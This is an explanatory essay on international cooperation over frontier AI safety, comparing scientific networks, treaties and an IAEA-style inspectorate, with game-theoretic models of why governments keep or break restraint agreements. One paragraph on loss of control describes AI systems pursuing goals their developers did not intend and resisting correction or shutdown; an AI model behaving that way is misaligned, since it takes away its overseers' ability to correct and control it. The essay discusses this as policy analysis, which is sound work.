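# International cooperation on AI safety: scientific networks, treaties and the IAEA model

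## The problem, and the three kinds of arrangement on offer

Governments, their scientists and international bodies cooperate on AI safety to limit the dangers of the most capable AI. This cooperation ranges from informal exchanges between testing bodies to proposals for a treaty with its own inspectors. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). "Independent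 oversight" could mean anything from experts reading each other's reports to inspectors with a right of entry, and most of the disagreement is about how strong it should be.

### Frontier AI, and why its dangers cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or reasoning about chemistry, without a separate design for each. Capability is hard to define in a legal text, so many proposals use compute as a proxy. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in elementary operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

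By late 2026, AI was influencing decisions that led to deaths. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that current wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that the technology was within reach of both states and non-state armed groups.

Misuse is the plainest way for AI to cause harm across borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that AI systems of that year could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve foundational problems in synthetic biology, and that AI could help attackers write malicious code. A user in one country can use a model run by a company in another to harm people in a third. Accidents can cross borders too. As systems improve, their owners have more reason to use them where a failure would do serious harm, and some of those failures would reach well beyond the country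 that allowed the deployment. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the regulating state, because models from places with lax rules can still cause harm there. They also cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a great many people will be able to create dangers that only a handful of developers could create a few years earlier.

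Loss of human control is the most disputed of the dangers. An AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, and people might struggle to correct it or shut it down. Ho and colleagues described making systems behave as intended in unfamiliar circumstances as a hard problem that may get harder. Röhrlich, a historian of nuclear governance, quotes the contrary view in the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that there is "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. The UN's own scientific panel was more concerned. In June 2026 it warned of "catastrophic harm" that AI systems might do by themselves or in the hands of malicious users, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

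Competition makes each of these dangers harder for a single government to deal with. A state that slows its own developers bears the disadvantage alone but shares the added safety with its rivals. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, races are also particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

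### Who would have to cooperate

The United States and China matter most, because the leading developers of frontier AI work there and the two governments treat each other as rivals in the field. Still, after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up an incident channel, a line by which one government warns another of a serious AI failure, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The UK is a smaller power in AI but has an established technical body, the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute"), which tests frontier models for the government.

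The United Nations can offer a common body of evidence and a forum in which every state has a seat, though it builds no frontier models itself. The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is responsible for the evidence. Its 40 experts are co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

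Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the models and much of the knowledge of how the models fail, so an agreement between governments achieves little unless it reaches them. Industry leaders disagree about how fast to proceed. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Meta and the chip designer Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same report mentions an agreement, relying mainly on self-regulation, that President Donald Trump had several top executives sign in September 2026.

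### Safety science

Rivals who will not accept common rules may still gain from sharing safety science, which is knowledge of how a technology fails and how to test it and make it safer. For frontier AI, this includes methods of finding out what a model can do, training techniques that make dangerous behaviour rarer, and procedures for releasing a system with less risk. It does not include rules about use. A test can show that a model will help its user design a toxin, but a legislature or regulator decides whether a company may sell that model.

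One country's findings help others because the same few models serve users all over the world. A weakness that one institute discovers in a model is present wherever people use it, and a second institute can use the discovery without taking anything from the first. A country with no testing body of its own stands to gain the most. According to UNRIC, Guterres said in Geneva in July 2026 that once governments agree on common ways of testing AI, gauging its risks and deciding who answers for it, "safety travels with the technology". In Bridgetown, Xinhua reported, he said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another and not face the same dangers alone.

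But sharing carries risks. Hatz summarises a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex safety and security technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In AI, a precise account of how to get past a model's protections is as useful to an attacker as to the people repairing them, and a thorough test result may reveal how capable a rival's model is.

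### A network, a treaty, a treaty with inspectors

Governments that want to cooperate can choose among three broad kinds of arrangement, and can combine them.

The lightest arrangement is a scientific network, in which scientists or national technical bodies share methods and findings. Members have no legal duties to one another, so they can withhold or ignore findings without breaking the law. The main example for frontier AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members carry out joint testing, in which national institutes run the same tests on the same AI models and compare results.

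A treaty regime is an agreement binding in international law, together with the bodies and procedures that carry it out. It need not involve inspectors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, was the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party reports on how it is meeting its obligations, the other parties may send written questions and comments, and all of them discuss the reports at review meetings every three years (IAEA, 2022). This is a form of peer review, which in nuclear safety means that experts from other countries or operators examine a country's or operator's practice. Parties are legally required to take part, but the pressure to improve comes mostly from having to explain themselves to people who understand the subject.

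The most demanding arrangement adds an agency that carries out inspections. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while promoting disarmament and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, including five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out its inspections (Liou, *Legally bound*). Inspection is one form of verification, which is any procedure one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Parties can also verify compliance with satellite images and accounting records.

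### How the IAEA entered the debate

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Röhrlich recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that May that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of a resource such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and set limits on the extent of deployment and on levels of security.

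Under the proposal, companies would first adopt parts of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The three wrote that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that the scheme could work. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also wanted to exempt models well below the threshold, which then included OpenAI's own products, from licences and audits, because the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies.

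Guterres said on 12 June 2023 that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He was answering a journalist's question at a briefing on online disinformation, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. When a reporter asked him to expand, he replied that only member states could create such a body. He liked the IAEA because it was a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" which also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Minutes later he doubted that firm regulation could work in parts of such a fast-moving field, since norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow, and he favoured codes of conduct that governments, companies and others would keep revising. The agency he described was a body of experts with fewer powers than the inspectorate OpenAI had in mind, which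 could hold back a product.

Under the IAEA model, an international agency would inspect AI development as the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some call AI governance, because it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States at once. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

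### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA has at least two tasks that bear on AI, and different rules govern them. Much of the debate treats the agency as if it had only one.

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Nuclear safety is the prevention of accidents and radiation harm. Consecutive paragraphs in Article III of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, authorise it to administer safeguards and to adopt safety standards. Under the Statute alone, the agency applies safeguards or safety standards to a state's own nuclear activities only if that state asks.

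The two jobs differ in what governments later agreed to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards through binding agreements with the IAEA. The agency had concluded comprehensive agreements with 182 states by May 2023, according to its *Safeguards agreements*. Each gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material under the state's control, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, have lighter terms. They offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA selects among them. So the two countries that matter most for frontier AI have never accepted, for their own nuclear programmes, the full inspection that people usually have in mind when they invoke the agency.

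Nuclear safety has some binding law, including the 1994 convention and a 1986 convention that obliges states to give early notice of an accident that could affect their neighbours, but the detailed standards are advisory. The IAEA must follow them in its own operations, but they "are not binding on states", according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. This is true even of the standards that use the word "shall". National regulators decide how to use them, and the IAEA says that ultimate responsibility for nuclear safety rests entirely with each state.

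OpenAI's 2023 proposal combined safeguards and nuclear safety without saying so. Its international authority would have a legal right to enter sites, as safeguards inspectors do, but would use it to test whether the work there meets safety standards. The IAEA has no such general power over the world's reactors. Guterres referred to the safety side of the nuclear field in November 2026, when he named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that had earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account", as Xinhua reported. National safety regulators do most of that work in nuclear energy.

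The right precedent for AI depends on the danger. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a model above an agreed compute threshold faces a safeguards problem, because the rival has a motive to hide something and its word is not enough. If the fear is instead that a company's model will fail inside a hospital or a power grid, the company and its government want to avoid the failure as much as anyone, so advice, peer review and prompt warning may help a good deal. Loss of control involves both problems, since nobody wants the accident but a state that believes it is in a race has reason to conceal how close it is coming to one.

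## How a network differs from a treaty in law and in practice

A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, while a state that ignores what its officials agreed in a network does not. In practice, some treaties constrain governments very little and some informal bodies constrain them a good deal, so political scientists have looked for finer distinctions than "binding" and "non-binding".

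### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed three scales in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct by the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what states must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

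How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how far it leaves disputes to a third party can vary independently. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but the two governments handled every dispute themselves. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and human rights in Europe, contained fairly precise commitments that its signatories expressly declined to make legally binding. World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property scored high on all three.

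Abbott, Keohane and colleagues defined the scales by features of the rules rather than their effects, so that researchers could study separately whether more legalised agreements work better. In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope objected that this view of law is too narrow. They argued that law also gets its force from legitimacy and from its fit with what people already do, neither of which the scales measure. The objection has some merit, but the scales are still useful for comparing what governments have agreed to.

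Many people would like a rule that no frontier AI model above a set capability is released before outside testing. Someone would have to decide which test shows that a model is above the set capability, whether "release" includes use inside the company or a preview for a few customers, and who counts as an outsider. As worded, the rule also requires only that testing takes place, so a developer could release a model that failed every test and still comply.

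### How officials cooperate without a treaty

Anne-Marie Slaughter gave the best-known account of government networks in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that a state acts abroad through its regulators, judges and legislators as well as its foreign ministry. These officials deal directly with their counterparts in other countries to exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and bring their rules closer together. Their networks need no ratification and can revise a document at the next meeting, and a regulator who wants to keep the respect of foreign colleagues has some reason to do what was agreed.

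Kal Raustiala's *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) examines networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission often needed evidence from abroad to pursue insider trading, so it signed memoranda of understanding, which are written but usually non-binding agreements, with foreign regulators and trained their staff. Over time, other countries' securities rules came to look more like American ones. Raustiala concluded that networks spread the regulatory models of powerful states and mostly supplement treaties. Officials who have worked together for years can make a later treaty easier to negotiate and carry out.

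Bank regulation shows how much a network can achieve without a treaty. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal on how much capital banks should hold. Foreign banks wanted access to New York and London, so their governments had good reason to join. By July 1988 the Basel Committee, a network of central banks and supervisors, had agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The agreement was not legally binding on states, but national regulators wrote it into their own rules, which bound the banks.

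Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), which examined the Basel Committee and the networks of securities and competition regulators. He pointed out that national regulators still answer to politicians and industries at home when they meet abroad. Networks therefore do well when every member gains from a common standard and none cares much which one it is. They struggle when the choice of standard creates winners and losers, or when each member would do better by cheating while the others comply, because they have no strong means of settling such disputes or policing compliance. The securities regulators' attempt to set their own capital standard collapsed in 1992, when the American side rejected a requirement lower than its existing one.

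Verdier's argument fits frontier AI well. A network could probably agree on how to test models, but it would have much more trouble making anyone delay a release. Two testing institutes that use different methods to measure whether a model can help design a pathogen both gain by settling on one, and neither loses much by giving up its own. The burden of a delay would fall mainly on the United States and China, and each would worry that the other was not really waiting.

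Networks of AI institutes are also at a disadvantage compared with bank supervisors, who can order a bank to raise more capital. A testing institute usually has no power to stop a release, so another part of its government would have to turn the network's recommendation into law.

### One rule in three forms

The testing rule would differ across the three kinds of arrangement. The table gives a plausible version for each, based on how existing networks and treaties operate.

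| | Scientific network | Treaty without inspectors | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rule | Technical staff of the national institutes | Diplomats and government lawyers, with technical advisers | Diplomats write the treaty; the agency's staff propose detailed testing rules to its governing board |
| Time to adopt | Months to about two years | Several years, including ratification | Several years, often more, plus time to hire and train inspectors |
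| Who can leave, and how | Any member, by no longer taking part | Any party, usually by written notice of three months to a year | Any party, by written notice, perhaps with a duty to give reasons |
| Who checks | Members compare test results; nobody checks that a release waited | Each government supervises its own developers and reports to the others | Inspectors examine records and models and report to the board |
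| What a breach costs | Embarrassment and perhaps less access to others' findings | Legal responsibility, and possibly suspension of the treaty by other parties | The same, plus a formal finding and whatever penalties the treaty provides |

Networks can reach agreement faster than treaty negotiators. The Basel Committee took about a year and a half to get from the Anglo-American proposal to a common text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectorate, took more than a decade to negotiate. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect only in April 1997. An AI capability threshold chosen at the start of such a process would be obsolete by the end.

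Treaty drafters can partly solve the problem of outdated rules by putting the general duty in the main text and the threshold in an annex that the parties can change without ratifying a new agreement. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works this way for substances it already covers. If its parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the limits by a qualified majority vote, and the new limits also bind the countries that voted against them. A similar clause could keep an AI treaty up to date, but governments might find it hard to accept because they would be agreeing in advance to rules they had not seen.

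If a treaty requires a few months' notice to withdraw, the other parties have some time to respond, but developing an AI model also takes months. A government could give notice when one of its companies began training a model and be free of the testing rule by the time the model was ready to launch. A longer notice period would prevent this, but it would also make cautious governments slower to join.

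Under a treaty without inspectors, a government might report that all its developers had waited for outside testing, and the other parties would have few ways to check. The rule would be legally binding, but the other parties would know hardly more about compliance than members of a network would. For a rule of this kind, how much outsiders can see probably matters more than the legal status of the text.

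### The Financial Action Task Force

An informal body can still impose heavy costs. The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its work later expanded to cover terrorist financing. No treaty created it, and its mandate states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

It scores much higher on the other two. Its 40 Recommendations come with detailed notes and a published method of assessment. Teams of experts, mostly from other countries, examine whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work, and the members then decide the ratings in plenary. Countries with serious weaknesses can be put on a "grey list" for increased monitoring. A "black list" names the few that the members consider most dangerous, and the task force calls on governments to take countermeasures against the worst of these.

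Banks impose most of the punishment. A bank that handles money from a listed country faces closer scrutiny from its own regulator, so it asks for more paperwork, charges more or turns the business away. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That effect is very large, and it is hard to separate entirely from listed countries' other troubles. Julia Morse also found a political effect in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), which showed that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in line with the task force's standards.

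The evidence that the lists reduce laundering is much thinner than the evidence that they lead countries to pass laws. The task force also applies pressure unevenly. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but the task force did not put the country on the grey list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list Russia in the two years that followed, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

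A similar body for AI could publish a list of countries whose developers release powerful models without outside testing. The list would need companies to act on it, as banks do. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers might do so if their own governments told them to treat listed countries as risky. This scheme could work against a mid-sized country that wanted to host careless developers, but it would be far less effective against the United States or China, which hold much of the market power it depends on.

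### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty with nearly the opposite profile. Its ministers adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, about two years after the negotiating committee first met. Early signatories included the United States, the UK, the EU and Israel, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

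The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 binds those that ratify it. Under Article 16, which resembles the testing rule, parties must require testing of AI systems before first use "where appropriate", and each party decides when that is. The article does not require an outside tester or set a capability threshold.

The convention has wide exemptions. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. They must also "address" risks from the rest of the private sector, which includes nearly all frontier development, but may choose their own measures instead of the convention's detailed obligations. They need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A government could therefore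 ratify it and still place almost no requirements on a frontier developer's unreleased models.

The convention also delegates little authority. Parties report to a conference of the parties themselves, the first time within two years of joining. Each must have a domestic oversight mechanism. If two parties disagree about how to interpret the convention, they negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. No court or inspector has final authority, and a party can leave by giving a little over three months' notice.

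Even these modest duties have been slow to take effect. A state that signs mainly expresses an intention to join, and it becomes a party only when it ratifies. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists signatures by Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June 2026, which brings the total to at least 20. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it already had its own AI Act, so ratification added few new obligations.

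The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force at least three months after that. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reported in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it (Magliveras 2026), but he overlooked the ratification by the EU, which is not a member state of the Council. The convention was therefore four ratifications short. Even if all four had arrived in September, it could not have taken effect before January 2027.

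In December 2026, the convention imposes less on any government than an unfavourable listing by the Financial Action Task Force, which has no legal force. That could change, because governments sometimes strengthen framework conventions later, as they did when they added the Montreal Protocol to the vague Vienna Convention on ozone after two years. Signatories may also adjust their national laws before they ratify. For now, the convention is mainly useful as a statement of shared principles and a framework for adding stricter commitments.

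### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sponsored a treaty organisation with a different purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

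A year from proposal to signature is fast for a treaty, and the agreement's content helps to explain the speed. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, its purposes include addressing AI risks together and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but only for civilian uses. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, build members' capacity, coordinate their strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. None of these functions commits a member to test a model, let alone delay one. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise puts capacity building first among the organisation's priorities, through training, joint research and policy exchanges.

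The agreement creates a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With the original 29 members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The organisation can also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A member must give at least a year's written notice to leave, and it still owes any unpaid contributions.

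The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes described China as the first founding member to approve it. Two more ratifications would legally establish the organisation. With three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras worried that a single vote could then decide matters, but decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained. His broader concern is fair, since an organisation that starts with three members and fails to attract the rest would have little claim to speak for the world.

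Magliveras also thought that WAICO might eventually produce binding principles on AI without another treaty. The voting rule would allow a reluctant minority to be outvoted, and the Council's task of aligning technical standards could provide a basis for such principles. But the functions he listed are about coordination and consensus, and a member that disliked a standard could argue that it had never agreed to be bound by one. Influence through supply seems more likely. A country that gets its models, training and cloud services from China may adopt Chinese technical standards along with them, whether or not the Council votes. SESEC leaves open whether members will have real pluralism or standards led by China.

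Supporters can reply that WAICO offers training, which many governments want more than a testing rule. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "being left behind in the AI race", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A country with few trained engineers and no testing institute can do little to carry out a duty to test frontier models. Training could give it the staff to take part in safety work later, though the agreement's list of functions does not guarantee that the training will cover safety.

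Kenya has been a member of the International Network, whose national institutes test AI models together, since the Network began in 2024, and it signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Once Kenya ratifies the agreement and it takes effect, Kenya will have to pay annual contributions to WAICO and give a year's notice before leaving, neither of which the Network requires. Yet a Kenyan official who wants to know whether a new model is safe to use in a hospital would learn more from the Network's test results than from anything the WAICO agreement obliges its members to provide.

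## Why governments keep agreements or break them

A government that has joined a network or ratified a treaty still has to decide repeatedly whether to comply. Complying is easy when it has nothing to gain from breaking the agreement. Otherwise, its choice depends on how much it would gain, how soon the other parties would find out, and what they could do about it.

### Coordination and cheating

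In a coordination problem, every party wants to do what the others are doing. Drivers keep to one side of the road without much policing because a driver who switches sides is likely to crash. Testing institutes that have agreed on a common method are in much the same position, so a network is enough to keep them using it.

In a cheating problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone breaks it than if everyone keeps it. An agreement to hold back powerful AI models has this structure if each government would most like its rivals' developers to wait while its own continue.

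The economist Scott Barrett warned in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that the ease with which states solve coordination problems is no reason to expect them to solve problems in which they can gain by cheating. No third party can enforce an agreement between states as a court enforces a contract between companies, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must be in each state's own interest.

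Barrett also noted that a treaty can combine the two problems. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, a country may want to join once enough others have, which makes joining a coordination problem. For example, if the members of an AI treaty sold advanced chips only to one another, most countries would want to join, but members would still be tempted to let their own developers break the rules.

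### Best effort and weakest member

Safety measures also differ in how one country's effort combines with another's. Economists usually add the contributions together. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Everyone's level of protection depends on the largest single contribution under the best-shot rule, and on the smallest under the weakest-link rule.

A new safety method is a best-effort good, since one country's discovery can serve everyone. But each country may wait for another to pay for it. If a method costs 50 to develop and is worth 20 to each of twenty countries, no country would develop it alone, even though it is worth 400 in total. A country that valued it at 60 would, and the countries with the leading developers probably have the most at stake. A network can then spread the method at little cost, but the method protects people only where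 developers use it.

Restraint often depends on the weakest member, because attackers everywhere can use a dangerous model that a single country lets its developers release.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer ran experiments in which people contributed one after another. Free riding, or leaving the effort to others, was least common under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines everyone's benefit, and most common under the best-shot rule, where the largest does. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that relaxes its safety rules also lowers its own protection, which gives it a reason for restraint. But a country that lets its developers go ahead may also gain sales, military advantage or a lead over a rival, and those private gains can make cheating worthwhile.

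### How many countries would join

Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that an agreement no outside party can enforce can do little when many countries share the problem. In *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, Karp and Zhao (2006) set out a simple model of this kind that also works for AI.

Each of N countries decides whether to restrain its developers. One country's restraint is worth b to every country, including itself, and costs that country c. Since b is less than c, no country restrains its developers alone. Since c is less than Nb, every country would be better off if all of them did. Countries first choose whether to join an agreement, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. If all k members restrain their developers, each gets kb − c, so restraint is worthwhile only if kb is greater than c. The stable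 group has the smallest whole number of members k that meets this condition.

With 20 countries, b = 3 and c = 10, four countries join. Each member gets 12 − 10 = 2, and each of the sixteen outsiders gets the full 12. The total gain is 200. If all twenty joined, each would get 60 − 10 = 50, for a total of 1,000.

The group stays at four because nobody gains by leaving or joining. If one member left, each of the other three would gain 9 from the group's restraint but lose 10 through its own, so they would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would lose its net gain of 2. If an outsider joined, it would get 15 − 10 = 5 instead of 12.

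Changing the cost of restraint while keeping N = 20 and b = 3 gives an odd result.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Countries that join | Total gain | Gain if all joined | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 112 | 1,120 | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 31 | 11 | 319 | 580 | 55% |
| 55 | 19 | 95 | 100 | 95% |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, a couple of countries find it worthwhile by themselves, and the rest can leave it to them. If the sacrifice is large, nearly every country has to join before restraint is worthwhile, but there is then little to gain. Karp and Zhao summarized the result by saying that such agreements are "effective only when they are unimportant".

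Whether countries join also depends on when their duties are set. In this model, members decide what to do after they know who has joined, so each knows that leaving could end the whole effort. If negotiators fix the duties first, as they did in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Karp and Zhao find that nobody joins, because leaving no longer changes what the others do. Negotiators can make each country's decision affect the others again by adding a clause, as the Kyoto Protocol did, that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries ratify it. A treaty on frontier AI could require ratification by both the United States and China, since neither would want to be bound while the other was not.

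The model probably underestimates how well large groups can cooperate. Karp and Zhao proposed letting members skip their duty if they paid a fine, most of which would be refunded to the membership. Each member's refund shrinks as the group grows, so skipping becomes more expensive, and one country's departure can again change what the rest do. At some levels of fine, every country signs. This approach might suit a duty to pay for testing, but it would be a poor way to handle a dangerous release because a fine could not undo it.

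Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, dropped the assumption that members cooperate fully. They found that membership could then be large and could grow over time, even from a small start. However, broad and shallow agreements tended to be shorter-lived than narrow and deep ones.

### Two rivals

A model of twenty equal countries fits frontier AI poorly, because restraint by the United States and China matters far more than restraint by anyone else. The table instead shows two rivals, A and B, with b = 6 and c = 10. The first number in each cell is A's payoff per period and the second is B's.

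| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| **A does not** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If the two governments met only once, both would refuse restraint and get nothing. But they meet repeatedly, and each can abandon the deal when it discovers that the other has cheated. A government that looks H periods ahead expects 2H from keeping the deal. If it cheats and stays hidden for T periods, it gets 6T, and nothing after the deal collapses. Cheating is the better choice only if 6T is greater than 2H, so it must stay hidden for more than H/3 periods. With a horizon of three years, the deal holds if each side can count on discovering a breach within a year.

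This calculation assumes a horizon that keeps moving forward. If both governments knew the agreement would end on a fixed date, each would be tempted to cheat once less than three times the detection delay remained, and each would expect the other to do the same. An AI treaty with a fixed expiry date could therefore start to fail well before that date.

A breach is also easier to deal with when there are only two parties. Threatening to end cooperation permanently is a weak deterrent, because both sides would rather resume it, and a cheater who expects quick forgiveness has little to fear. The victim could instead require the cheater to practise restraint for a period while the victim does not. The victim would get 6, more than it gets from ordinary cooperation, so it would have reason to carry out the punishment. The cheater would get −4, which more than cancels its gain from one period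 of cheating.

Retaliation works badly when many countries are involved. If nineteen of the twenty countries in the earlier example suspended their restraint to punish the twentieth, each would get 3 instead of 50, and they would soon prefer to forgive. Barrett showed that once parties can renegotiate, the usual proof that patient players can sustain cooperation fails for three or more of them. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, he found that three countries could be too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while 200 could sustain it on others, but only when the gains were small.

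The model's biggest omission for AI is a lasting lead. In the model, a cheater gets nothing after discovery. If hidden work instead leaves it with an advantage worth 1 in every later period, cheating pays when it stays hidden for more than H/5, or a little over seven months if H is three years. If the advantage is worth 2 or more, cheating pays however soon the rival finds out, provided the cheater has had time to gain the lead. The lead might also leave the rival unable to punish the cheater. A government that believed this about frontier AI would have reason to break an agreement first, simply because it feared the other side would.

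Nobody knows how large such a lead would be. It would be small if rivals could copy the cheater's methods in a few months, and very large if the cheater's AI systems could speed up development of their successors. The model also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely as governments try to detect cheating sooner, and it treats each country as a single actor with full control over its companies.

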